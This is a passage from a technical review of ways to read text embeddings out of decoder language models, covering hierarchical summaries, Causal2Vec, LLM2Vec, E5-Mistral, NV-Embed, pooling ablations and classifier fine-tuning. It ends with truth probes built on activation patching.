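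The hierarchical method's benefit in Mistral-7B seems to depend on the summaries at the front. On five of the datasets, the method averaged 24.8, compared with 21.5 for the plain mean. It also reads an earlier layer than the plain mean does, but moving the plain mean to an earlier layer raised its average only to 21.7. Using only the local placeholders, which pass information back within a sentence, also gave 21.7.

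The differences between models are larger on long documents. These figures are averages over four datasets, with 512 or 8,192 tokens of each document in the input.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 512 | Mistral-7B, 8,192 | Gemma2-9B, 512 | Gemma2-9B, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16.6 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| Echo, mean | 19.0 | 23.8 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| Token Prepending, mean | 18.0 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
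| Hierarchical, mean | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 35.7 |

In Gemma2-9B, echo embeddings score about half as high as the plain mean at both lengths, and Token Prepending does almost as badly at 8,192 tokens. Over-compression can't be the whole reason, because a summary that contained too little would only fail to help, and these scores are 16 to 19 points below those of a mean with no summary. The extra material apparently disturbs the other states.

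The results for different block sizes also only partly support the over-compression argument. Ding and colleagues varied the number of sentences per summary from 1 to 64 in Mistral-7B, with about 16,000 tokens of context. On 2WikiMultihopQA, every version with several summaries scored at least 28, compared with 23.2 for a single summary of the whole document. On SummScreenFD, a collection of television transcripts, the single summary scored 60.1, while the versions with several summaries scored at most 56.8.

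The hierarchical method is weak on sentence similarity. Over five datasets, Mistral-7B scored 53.6 with it, 64.5 with echo embeddings and 67.9 with the one-word prompt. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the texts. A single sentence gives the method only one summary, which makes it almost the same as Token Prepending. But echo embeddings scored higher on the same short texts, so a second reading of the text seems to transfer much more information than one copied state does.

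Some of the hierarchical method's benefit may not come from giving earlier tokens access to later ones. Ding and colleagues also applied the method to NV-Embed-v2, which already has bidirectional attention, and scores on three retrieval datasets still rose by 1.6 to 2.2 points. The added positions may simply give the model more room for computation. In the frozen models, some of the benefit may also come from the averaging. The paper's definition of the mean includes the placeholders, so copies of the sentence-final states enter the average and give the ends of sentences extra weight.

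### Adding a vector from a second model

Causal2Vec, by Lin and colleagues, gets its summary from a separate encoder. E5-base-v2, a bidirectional model with 110 million parameters, processes the text first, and averaging its states gives a vector $h$. A small trained network converts $h$ to the size of the language model's input vectors:

$$C = \sigma(hW_1^\top)\,W_2^\top$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The language model then receives the task instruction, the vector $C$, the text and an EOS token, in that order. Every token of the text can attend to $C$ without any change to the causal mask.

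The embedding concatenates the final states at $C$ and the EOS token. Because $C$ comes before the text, its state can't attend to any of the text's tokens and gets all its information about the text from the encoder. Words near the end of the text therefore have no special influence on it, which is why Lin and colleagues expected the concatenated readout to reduce recency bias.

Causal2Vec needs training, so its scores are comparable only with those of other trained models. Lin and colleagues used about 1.5 million public examples and a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for placing a query closer to a matching passage than to others. The table gives averages over the 56 English MTEB datasets for models trained on public retrieval data. LLM2Vec, BehnamGhader and colleagues' method, removes the causal mask.

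| Base model | Echo, trained | LLM2Vec, trained | Causal2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LLaMA-1.3B | 62.01 | 61.85 | 62.63 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | – | 64.14 | 64.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.68 | 64.80 | 66.10 |

Among models trained on this kind of data and given no examples in the prompt, the Mistral-7B score is the highest the paper lists, 0.23 points above the next best. Another model that uses examples in the prompt scores 66.08, and Causal2Vec with examples scores 66.85. Lin and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately on 30 of the datasets.

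| Version | S-LLaMA-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EOS state, without the added vector | 61.81 | 64.84 |
| EOS state, with the added vector | 62.19 | 65.44 |
| Average of the two states | 62.67 | 65.55 |
| Two states joined (Causal2Vec) | 62.83 | 65.85 |
| Encoder's and language model's embeddings joined | 61.92 | 65.02 |

The added vector improves the EOS state by 0.4 to 0.6 points, and joining the two states adds another 0.4 to 0.6. The last row rules out the simplest explanation, that any combination of two models would do as well. But the joined embedding is also twice as long as the others, with 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096 in Mistral-7B. Averaging the two states keeps the shorter length and beats the EOS state by only 0.1 points in that model, so much of the gain from the second state may come from the longer vector. The paper gives no error estimates for these small differences.

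The joined readout also remains mostly a last-token readout. Let $c$ be the state at the added vector's position and $e$ the EOS state. If these states have the same lengths in two texts, the cosine similarity of the joined vectors is

$$\frac{\|c\|^2\cos_c + \|e\|^2\cos_e}{\|c\|^2+\|e\|^2}$$

where $\cos_c$ and $\cos_e$ are the similarities of the separate parts. In Mistral-7B, on a retrieval dataset of medical abstracts, $\|c\|$ averages 111 and $\|e\|$ averages 338. The EOS state then has 90% of the weight. On a sentence similarity dataset, where the lengths are 175 and 323, it has 77%. This fits the earlier noise test, in which irrelevant text at the end hurt Causal2Vec less than an ordinary last-token model but still cost it 4.9 points.

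Computing time rises only slightly, from 51 to about 52 milliseconds per pair on the medical abstracts. The main drawbacks are the training, which takes about 33 hours on one A100 processor for a 7B model, and the storage, which doubles for each embedding.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version that used Token Prepending instead of the encoder's vector. It scored 61.66 in S-LLaMA-1.3B and 64.93 in Mistral-7B, almost the same as the version with no added vector. A trained model can learn to collect the text's content at the EOS token, so copying that token's state to the front may add little.

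### Removing the mask

BehnamGhader and colleagues remove the causal mask entirely. This step takes no training, but the model was pretrained only with the mask in place. For example, the first token could previously attend only to itself, and now it attends to the whole text. This changes its state and the input to every later layer.

LLM2Vec therefore adds two rounds of training. The first, masked next-token prediction, replaces some of the tokens with an underscore and trains the model to recover them. For a set $H$ of hidden positions, the loss is

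$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in H} \log p(x_i \mid h_{i-1})$$

The model predicts the token at position $i$ from the state at position $i-1$, because pretraining already trained each state to predict the next token. In "The verdict _ guilty", it predicts "was" from the state at "verdict", which can now attend to "guilty". The token must be hidden, because the state at "verdict" could otherwise copy it.

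The second round, called SimCSE, teaches the model to represent whole sentences. The model processes each sentence twice with dropout, which sets a random part of its internal values to zero. The result is two slightly different vectors, $z_i$ and $z_i'$. For each sentence in a batch, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all sentences in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.05, the two versions of a sentence have a similarity of 0.95, and the batch has one other sentence. If the other sentence's similarity is 0.90, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it is 0.50, the fraction is 0.9999 and the loss is almost zero. Training thus moves different sentences apart, which counteracts the high similarity between all texts that large constant components cause. It requires no labels,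 and it doesn't tell the model which different sentences mean the same thing.

Both rounds use Wikipedia text and take 1,000 steps each. For a 7B model on one A100, the first round takes about 100 minutes and the second about three hours. BehnamGhader and colleagues chose the share of hidden tokens separately for each model by testing on a similarity dataset, settling on 80% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the others. That dataset is also part of MTEB, so this choice may have inflated the scores slightly.

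The table gives averages over all 56 datasets. The causal models use the position-weighted mean, and the models without a mask use the plain mean. The last row shows results from BehnamGhader and colleagues' own run of echo embeddings, without training.

| Version | S-LLaMA-1.3B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 35.05 | 44.54 | 42.46 | 43.98 |
| Mask removed, no training | – | – | 46.86 | 30.56 |
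| After masked next-token prediction | 41.43 | 45.70 | 49.43 | 48.84 |
| After SimCSE as well | 49.42 | 55.36 | 56.80 | 56.23 |
| Echo, no training | 39.10 | 45.36 | 50.26 | 45.32 |

Removing the mask lowers Llama-3-8B's score by 13 points and its retrieval score from 15.17 to 3.90. The first round of training more than recovers the loss. In LLaMA-2-7B, though, removing the mask and doing the first round of training together add only 1.2 points to the causal score. Echo embeddings do about as well as this version in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but clearly worse in Llama-3-8B.

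The largest gain comes from SimCSE, which doesn't require removing the mask. BehnamGhader and colleagues also applied SimCSE to the causal models and tested them on 15 datasets. The next table shows each version's results with its best readout.

| Model | Causal | Causal, with SimCSE | Mask removed, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LLaMA-1.3B | 34.99 | 47.13 | 52.40 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.85 | 53.55 | 58.97 |
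| Mistral-7B | 44.01 | 53.95 | 60.50 |

Between 50% and 70% of LLM2Vec's total gain can be achieved without removing the causal mask. The remaining 5 to 7 points are a better estimate of bidirectional attention's contribution than the total gain, but they also include the effect of the first round of training.

The same experiment supports the explanation for the position-weighted mean. With the causal mask and SimCSE, that readout scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than the plain mean. After both rounds without the mask, when all tokens have the same access, the plain mean scores 2.2 to 3.2 points higher. The EOS state scores lowest in both cases.

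### Why Mistral-7B tolerates the change

Mistral-7B gains 4.4 points when its causal mask is removed, without any training. In the test with shared openings, removing the mask was enough to bring its representations of sentences with similar endings closer together, whereas S-LLaMA-1.3B showed a clear separation only after training with masked next-token prediction.

To find out why, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask, and compared each token's two states at every layer. The cosine similarity was low almost everywhere in S-LLaMA-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, but very high throughout Mistral-7B. Other paragraphs and other versions of Mistral-7B gave the same result.

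They speculate that Mistral's pretraining included some bidirectional attention. In prefix language modelling, for example, the tokens of an opening passage can all attend to one another, and the model predicts what follows. A model trained this way would have learned to use later tokens. Lin and colleagues also consider unusual pretraining the likely reason.

The measurements are compatible with this but don't establish it. High similarity shows that removing the mask barely changes the states, which explains why it does little harm. But similarity would also be high if Mistral-7B attended little to later tokens for some other reason. The gain has to come from the small part of the states that does change, and cosine similarity can't be used to identify what that part contains. Echo embeddings also help Mistral-7B more than the other three models, by 7.8 points compared with 0.8 to 4.1,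 even though they keep the mask. What makes Mistral-7B unusual may therefore not be limited to how it handles bidirectional attention. A record of how Mistral trained the model would settle this, but neither team cites one.

### Which repairs suit a probe

A developer who wants good embeddings can choose a method by score and cost, but a researcher probing a particular model also needs states that the model itself computes.

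| Method | Model's weights | States that the readout uses |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Same | The model's ordinary states, for an input with two copies of the text |
| Token Prepending, either version | Same | States altered between layers |
| Causal2Vec | Different after training | States that depend on a second model |
| LLM2Vec | Different after training | States computed without the causal mask |

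Only echo embeddings leave the model's computation unchanged. The second copy of the text can't affect the first, so the first copy's states are exactly those the model would compute for a single copy, if the same words precede the text in both cases. A researcher can therefore get both sets of states from one pass and compare probes on the two to see how much the second reading adds.

The second copy is still an unusual input. If a probe detects a false statement there, the model can represent the falsehood after reading the text once and starting to rewrite it, but it may not have done so at the same words in the first copy.

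Token Prepending adds no outside information, so a successful probe shows that the model's own weights can extract the property, though only from combinations of states that never occur in normal use. With Causal2Vec, the property may come from the encoder instead of the language model.

LLM2Vec is a less obvious case. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained on Wikipedia because the models had presumably seen it in pretraining, and they assume that the training teaches the models only how to attend to later tokens and represent sequences. Even if they are right, the converted model can combine an early word with a later one at a position where the original model could not access the later one. A probe may then find a property that the original model never computed at that position.

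## Does training a model for embeddings settle the choice?

Training a model for embeddings narrows the gap between the readouts but doesn't settle which is better. Frozen Mistral-7B scored about 21 points lower with an EOS token than with mean pooling. After embedding training, the EOS token did slightly better than the mean in one study of the same model and slightly worse in another. The result depends on the training data, the task and the attention mask.

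### How training shapes the position it reads

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, trained the Mistral-7B embedding model usually called E5-Mistral. They append an EOS token to every query and document and use its last-layer state as the embedding. The query also starts with a one-sentence description of the task. The loss, InfoNCE, has the same form as SimCSE's but compares a query with documents:

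$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\phi(q,d^+)}{\phi(q,d^+)+\sum_{n_i\in N}\phi(q,n_i)}, \qquad \phi(q,d)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(h_q,h_d)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d^+$ is a relevant document, $N$ is a set of irrelevant ones, $h_q$ and $h_d$ are the EOS states, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.02. The irrelevant documents include others from the same batch and "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't.

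The low temperature makes small differences in similarity matter. If the relevant document has a similarity of 0.80 and the only irrelevant one has 0.75, the fraction is 0.92 and the loss is 0.08. With a temperature of 1, the fraction would be 0.51 and the loss 0.67. The loss also pushes each irrelevant document away in proportion to its $\phi$, so it pushes a document at 0.75 about 1,800 times as hard as one at 0.60. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the documents the model is most likely to confuse with the relevant one.

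The readout determines which top-layer states receive the training signal directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. With an EOS readout, only the top-layer state at the EOS token receives $g$. With mean pooling, each of the $n$ top-layer states receives $g/n$. Training with an EOS readout still changes the lower-layer states that the EOS token attends to, but it doesn't directly train the other top-layer states to be useful. Switching readouts after training can therefore produce poor vectors, even if the new readout would have worked well when used in training.

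Contrastive training can train a model to collect a text's content at an EOS token, which pretraining did little to encourage. But it can't remove the causal mask's limits on the mean. When two texts begin the same way, the states of the shared beginning are identical whatever the weights are, so the model can only learn to make the later states contribute more to the mean.

To compare the readouts, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model with each one on synthetic data and MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. All three models kept the causal mask.

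| MTEB task | Datasets | EOS token | Mean pooling | Position-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 12 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Clustering | 11 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Retrieval | 15 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 10 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| All tasks | 56 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 64.0 |

The EOS token scores 0.4 points higher overall, but the mean scores 0.2 points higher on retrieval and similarity. These are single runs without error estimates. Evaluating one model took about three days on eight V100 processors, so repeated runs would take a lot of compute. Removing the task instructions lowered the score by 4.2 points, and starting from LLaMA-2-7B lowered it by 1.6. Halving the rank of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, raised it by 0.3. The difference between readouts is therefore about as small as the effect of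 a routine training setting.

Contrastive training doesn't always make the EOS token perform as well as mean pooling, though. When BehnamGhader and colleagues trained causal models with SimCSE, the EOS token still scored lowest. E5-Mistral trained for fewer steps than the 1,000 used with SimCSE, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. The task may explain it, because SimCSE matches two versions of one sentence, while E5-Mistral was trained to match queries with differently worded documents, often among hard negatives.

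A separate test shows that a trained EOS state can retain a detail from far back in a text. Wang and colleagues hid a person's name and passkey at a random position in each of 100 documents made of repeated filler sentences, then searched for the document with a given person's passkey. E5-Mistral always found the right one in documents of up to 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell quickly beyond that, but a change to the position encoding kept it above 90% up to 32,000 tokens. This is an easy case because only the name and passkey differ between documents. Even so, recency bias evidently doesn't prevent the final position from encoding early information once training rewards it.

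### EOS, mean and learned pooling in NV-Embed

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Embed*, also started from Mistral-7B but found that the mean did better than the EOS token. They compared both with a learned readout, which they call latent attention. It has a trainable table $D$ of 512 vectors, and each token's last-layer state $h_i$ attends to this table. A small network (MLP) then transforms the result, and the readout averages over tokens. Leaving out its eight separate heads, the calculation is

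$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{MLP}\big(\text{softmax}(h_i D^\top)\,D\big)$$

This is still mean pooling, applied to transformed states. The layer processes each state separately, so it can't move information between positions. It could reduce dilution by turning uninformative states into vectors that have little effect on the average.

The training has two stages. The first uses retrieval data and treats the other documents in a batch as irrelevant. The second adds classification, clustering and similarity data and drops that assumption, because two texts in one batch may belong to the same class. The next table gives MTEB averages for NV-Embed-v1 after each stage and for NV-Embed-v2, which uses better training data.

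| Version | Mask | EOS token | Mean pooling | Latent attention | Mean minus EOS | Latent minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, stage 1 | Causal | 60.06 | 62.32 | 63.39 | 2.26 | 1.07 |
| v1, stage 1 | None | 62.68 | 64.00 | 64.18 | 1.32 | 0.18 |
| v1, stage 2 | Causal | 66.50 | 68.13 | 68.47 | 1.63 | 0.34 |
| v1, stage 2 | None | 67.85 | 68.97 | 69.32 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| v2 | Causal | 70.85 | 71.38 | 71.61 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
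| v2 | None | 71.63 | 71.71 | 72.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The mean scores higher than the EOS token in every row, but its lead shrinks with further training and better data. Without a mask, the lead falls from 1.32 points to 0.08. The smallest gaps can't be trusted because several of the paper's averages don't match the category scores they summarise. For example, the EOS token's causal average in v2 comes to 70.60 instead of 70.85. The paper also tested a self-attention layer as a readout, but those results are unreliable because three rows of its v2 scores are identical to the EOS token's.

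Removing the causal mask raises the EOS token's score in every version, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, even though it can already attend to the whole text with the mask. This is probably because earlier tokens can now use later ones, which improves the states that the EOS token attends to.

The better readout can also depend on the task. In v2 without the causal mask, the EOS token scores higher than the mean on retrieval (62.13 to 61.81) but lower on sentence similarity (82.27 to 84.35). With the causal mask, the mean scores higher on both.

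Lee and colleagues suggest that recency bias explains the EOS token's lower scores, but they didn't test how position affects those scores. Their explanation also has to account for the narrower gap in v2, which kept the same architecture and changed only the data. If recency bias is the cause, training on better data apparently overcomes most of it.

The NV-Embed results conflict with the E5-Mistral ablation, in which the EOS token scored higher than the mean with the same base model and mask. The training data and procedure differ, and the treatment of instructions may too. NV-Embed leaves the instruction's tokens out of the embedding. If the E5-Mistral ablation included them in the mean, the mean would be at a disadvantage. Random variation between training runs could also account for a difference of 0.4 points.

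### Learned pooling compared with the EOS token

To vary only the pooling and the mask, Tang and Yang trained five models from Mistral-7B on the same 1.4 million examples, for at most 1,000 steps each. The baseline reads the EOS token with a causal mask. The others use a trainable layer to combine hidden states, either from the last layer or from all layers. The table shows the baseline's scores out of 100 and the other models' differences from the baseline. An asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.05.

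| Readout and mask | Similarity | Classification | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOS token, causal | 83.02 | 72.44 | 53.94 | 45.03 |
| Trainable, last layer, causal | +1.29* | −0.35 | +1.02 | −0.76 |
| Trainable, all layers, causal | +1.18* | −0.33 | +1.35 | −0.17 |
| Trainable, last layer, no mask | +0.95* | −4.83 | +2.13 | −4.93* |
| Trainable, all layers, no mask | +1.66* | −1.43* | +2.26* | −2.46* |

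No design is best on every task. With the causal mask in place, trainable pooling helps significantly only on similarity tasks. Using trainable pooling and also removing the mask improves retrieval but makes clustering worse.

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between two models on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. With $n$ datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$, which is 0.125 for four datasets. The test therefore can't show a significant difference for reranking, pair classification or summarisation, and Tang and Yang leave these tasks out.

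Because the test uses ranks, a large average difference can be non-significant. The 4.83-point loss on classification isn't significant, while the 1.43-point loss is. A few datasets with very large losses can lower the average a lot without showing a consistent pattern. The test also treats each trained model as fixed, so it shows whether a difference is consistent across datasets, but not whether it would recur if the models were retrained.

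The results only partly carried over to a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B. All four alternatives improved similarity significantly, by 2.3 to 3.7 points, but none improved retrieval, and the two without a mask were significantly worse on classification.

Tang and Yang don't test plain mean pooling with either mask. For the causal mask, they justify the omission partly by citing the E5-Mistral paper, whose ablation shows a loss of only 0.4 points from mean pooling. A mean-pooled model trained on their data might have matched or beaten one that uses the EOS token.

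The study also can't fully separate the effect of the mask from that of the readout. The all-layer version takes each layer's EOS state with the causal mask and each layer's average over all tokens without it, so the difference between these two models reflects both changes.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Developers can also train a decoder and a readout together for classification. The readout then feeds a small classifier that learns which parts of the vector to use, so cosine similarity doesn't matter.

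In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 models on GLUE, a benchmark of English tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Mask | Last-token | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Causal | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B | None | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Causal | 90.4 | 87.5 |
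| Gemma-2 9B | None | 90.9 | 89.7 |

With the causal mask, the last token leads the mean by 4.1 and 2.9 points, and a learned attention readout by 2.6 and 2.0. These gaps are much larger than in E5-Mistral, possibly because of the kind of task. Most GLUE tasks require judging how two texts relate. With a causal mask, tokens in the first text can't attend to the second, so their states can't encode the relation, but the mean still includes them. An embedding model processes the query and the document separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

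Without the mask, the mean improves by 4.9 points in the smaller model and 2.2 in the larger one, while the last token gains only 0.5 in both. Even the states of the first few tokens work almost as well as the last token's, with scores of 88.7 and 90.4.

In a causal model, a token at the start of the input is useless as a readout by comparison. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) tested this readout and three others in Llama-3.2-3B on two sets of patent texts. One set has five classes and a single label per text, and the other has 14 categories and multiple labels per text. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model predicts. Each result covers four training runs, except the maximum on the single-label set, which covers three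 because one run failed.

| Readout | Single-label F1 | Multi-label F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token | 0.853 ± 0.011 | 0.866 ± 0.005 |
| Mean pooling | 0.864 ± 0.006 | 0.851 ± 0.010 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.834 ± 0.010 | 0.840 ± 0.007 |
| Trainable token at the start | 0.301 ± 0.019 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

The causal mask is a better explanation for the trainable token's failure than the limited training budget Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest. A token before the text can't attend to any of it, so its state is the same for every patent, and the classifier would give every patent the same answer no matter how long it was trained. On the multi-label task, a score of zero would be expected if none of the 14 categories applies often enough to cross the prediction threshold of 0.5.

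Mean pooling scores 0.011 higher than the last token on the single-label set and 0.015 lower on the multi-label set. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs elsewhere in the paper, where two runs of the last-token model with the same settings and seed scored 0.785 and 0.858 on the multi-label set. The test sets are also small, with 400 and 533 patents. The safest conclusion is that both readouts work for these tasks and neither is clearly better.

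### Whether removing the mask still helps

Removing the mask helped in NV-Embed and in the Gemma classifiers, but it considerably harmed a smaller model. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) studies typed-decision models, which read a text and one or more questions with fixed options and return a probability for each option. In one design, an option's score depends on the cosine similarity between a vector for the question and a vector for the option. Each vector can come from the last token of the question or option, or from the average over all its tokens.

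Rastogi trained Qwen3-0.6B with every combination of these readouts, with and without the causal mask. The scores are average accuracies, in percent, on the 15 datasets used in training and on five held-out ones.

| Question readout | Option readout | Training datasets, causal | Training datasets, no mask | Held-out, causal | Held-out, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Last | 82.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 66.2 |
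| Mean | Last | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| Mean | Mean | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Last | Mean | 81.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 64.4 |

With the causal mask, reading the last token of both spans works best, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the training datasets and 1.2 to 1.8 on the held-out ones. Removing the mask lowers the score of every combination, by 3.5 to 6.0 points on the training datasets and 5.4 to 11.8 on the held-out ones. The losses are especially large on Belebele, a four-option reading comprehension test, where accuracy with last-token readouts falls from 66.3% to 41.2%.

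Part of the explanation may be that the mask does little harm here. The prompt puts the text first, then the question, then the options, so every token in a question or option can already attend to the whole text. Removing the mask gives those tokens little useful information, but it changes the states of the text tokens, and the model has to adapt to that.

The next table compares the effect of removing the mask across these studies, with the same readout before and after. For Qwen3-0.6B, the readout applies to both spans. The studies use different measures, so only the signs and rough sizes of the effects are comparable.

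| Model | Measure | Change with last token | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v1 (Mistral-7B) | MTEB | +1.35 | +0.84 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (Mistral-7B) | MTEB | +0.78 | +0.33 |
| Gemma-2 2B | GLUE | +0.5 | +4.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | GLUE | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Training datasets | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Held-out datasets | −11.8 | −6.1 |

Mistral-7B is a favourable case because its score rises when the mask is removed, even without training. The Gemma results show that it isn't the only model that can benefit. Qwen3-0.6B is much smaller, and Rastogi used one training recipe and one seed for all eight versions. The paper acknowledges that longer training or larger adapters might recover the loss. LLM2Vec's first round of training recovered the loss in Llama-3-8B. The Qwen3 result is a reason to check the effect before removing the mask from a small model, but it isn't evidence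 that bidirectional attention is worse in general.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before Represent*, also recommend keeping the causal mask in embedding models for specialised fields such as medicine. They add a few "bottleneck" tokens after the text and train the model to write an answer that can attend to those tokens but not to the text, so the tokens have to carry everything the answer needs from the text. They then train the model contrastively, using the final bottleneck token's state as the embedding.

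The paper's evidence about the mask is doubtful because the comparison probably contains the wrong figures. In it, the model scores 75.59 with the causal mask and 64.35 without it. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two numbers are the Recall@10 (the share of relevant documents that appear in the first ten results) and nDCG@10 of a single model trained only contrastively. The bottleneck model had also already reached a Recall@10 of 90.33 before contrastive training, so a drop to 75.59 afterwards would be large and unexplained.

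The paper's medical retrieval results concern last-token readouts more directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer data gave an nDCG@10 of 45.98, and the bottleneck version gave 80.60, both without contrastive training. If these figures are right, forcing the answer to depend on the final positions can by itself make their states useful for search. Liang and colleagues didn't try a mean readout, so the gain doesn't show which readout is better.

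### Embedding models and leaderboard rank

Both readouts and both masks appear among the leading embedding models. The next table lists seven models from 2024, all based on Mistral-7B, with their average scores on the 56 English MTEB datasets.

| Model | Readout | Mask | MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-mistral-7b-instruct | EOS token | Causal | 66.63 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | EOS token | Causal | 67.56 |
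| SFR-Embedding-2R | EOS token | Causal | 70.31 |
| LLM2Vec-Mistral | Mean | None | 64.80 |
| GritLM-7B | Mean | None | 66.76 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | Latent attention, then mean | None | 69.32 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Latent attention, then mean | None | 72.31 |

Rastogi reports that Qwen3 Embedding, a more recent family of open models, keeps the causal mask and reads the last token. Liang and colleagues instead group it with methods that remove the mask. Rastogi's description is probably correct, because it is more specific and comes from a study that used the published models.

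A model's rank can't show how good its readout is, because scores vary so much among models with the same readout and mask. SFR-Embedding-2R is E5-Mistral with further training, and it scores 3.7 points higher than E5-Mistral. NV-Embed-v2 scores 3.0 points above v1 with the same architecture, and GritLM-7B scores 2.0 points above LLM2Vec-Mistral. In the controlled comparisons on MTEB, replacing the EOS readout with mean pooling changed the score by at most 2.3 points, and usually by much less. E5-Mistral and GritLM-7B differ in both readout and mask, yet their scores are only 0.13 points apart.

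Changes in the training data can affect scores more than the choice of readout. For NV-Embed-v2, Lee and colleagues trained the model to match each text with other examples of the same class instead of the class name, which an earlier version had used. That change alone raised the average score by 1.5 points. Better hard negatives, more retrieval data and synthetic examples together added another 1.6 points.

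A high average can also reflect how closely the training data resemble the benchmark. NV-Embed-v2 leads E5-Mistral by 5.7 points. When each task is weighted by its number of datasets, classification accounts for 2.5 of those points, clustering 1.6 and retrieval 1.5. Lee and colleagues trained NV-Embed-v2 on the training portions of many of MTEB's classification datasets and on texts from the same sources as its clustering datasets, after removing texts that matched the clustering test sets. This practice is common and legitimate, but much of the lead therefore comes from tasks for which the model had closely related training examples.

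Embedding training also doesn't guarantee better states for other uses. Rastogi tried Qwen3 Embedding as the starting point for the decision model, with last-token readouts and a causal mask. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 86.9% on the held-out datasets, compared with 88.9% for the general Qwen3 model of the same size.

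## Do probes for truth and sentiment favour the same readout?

The best direct comparison suggests that truth and sentiment probes favour different readouts, though only slightly. Truth probes did better on the last token and sentiment probes did better on the mean, but the sentiment result could be due to chance. Earlier experiments had traced both properties to particular tokens in a model's input text, which suggests why the readouts might differ, but those experiments didn't compare the two readouts.

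### Truth at the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find the hidden states that affect a model's judgement of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved every hidden state from that run. They copied the saved states into the Chicago run one at a time and measured how far each moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

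Copying had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and at the statement's last word and full stop. The effect at the end of the statement is consistent with the causal mask. "The city of Chicago is in" is neither true nor false on its own, so no state before "Canada" can encode whether the whole statement is true.

Patching alone can't show that these states encode truth, because a copied state also contains other differences between the two runs, such as the name of the city. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on the state at the full stop, without the labelled examples in the prompt. They preferred the full stop to the last word because states at the last word sometimes clustered by that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

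Marks and Tegmark's probes also worked on new topics. Those trained on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models. The probes were also detecting more than plausible text. Negated statements are often likely when false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict.

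Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses these directions by adding them to the states at the end of false statements about translations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a real true one. They fitted two directions on city statements and their negations. In the 13B model, the difference between the average true and false states scored 0.85 and a logistic regression direction scored 0.33, though both classified translation statements about equally well. But a direction for likely text also scored 0.70, which they could not explain, so a large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

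The model doesn't always store truth information at the end of the statement. In the 70B model, patching found it there for statements about cities but not for translations. Adding a truth direction at that position still changed the model's answers about translations, so the model can apparently use truth information there even when it doesn't normally store it there.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later proposed a reason why models might encode truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so knowing whether one statement is true helps predict the next. The model memorised individual facts before it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction. They also found evidence of this pattern in pretrained models. If the explanation is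 right, knowing whether a statement is true should be most useful to the model just after the statement ends.

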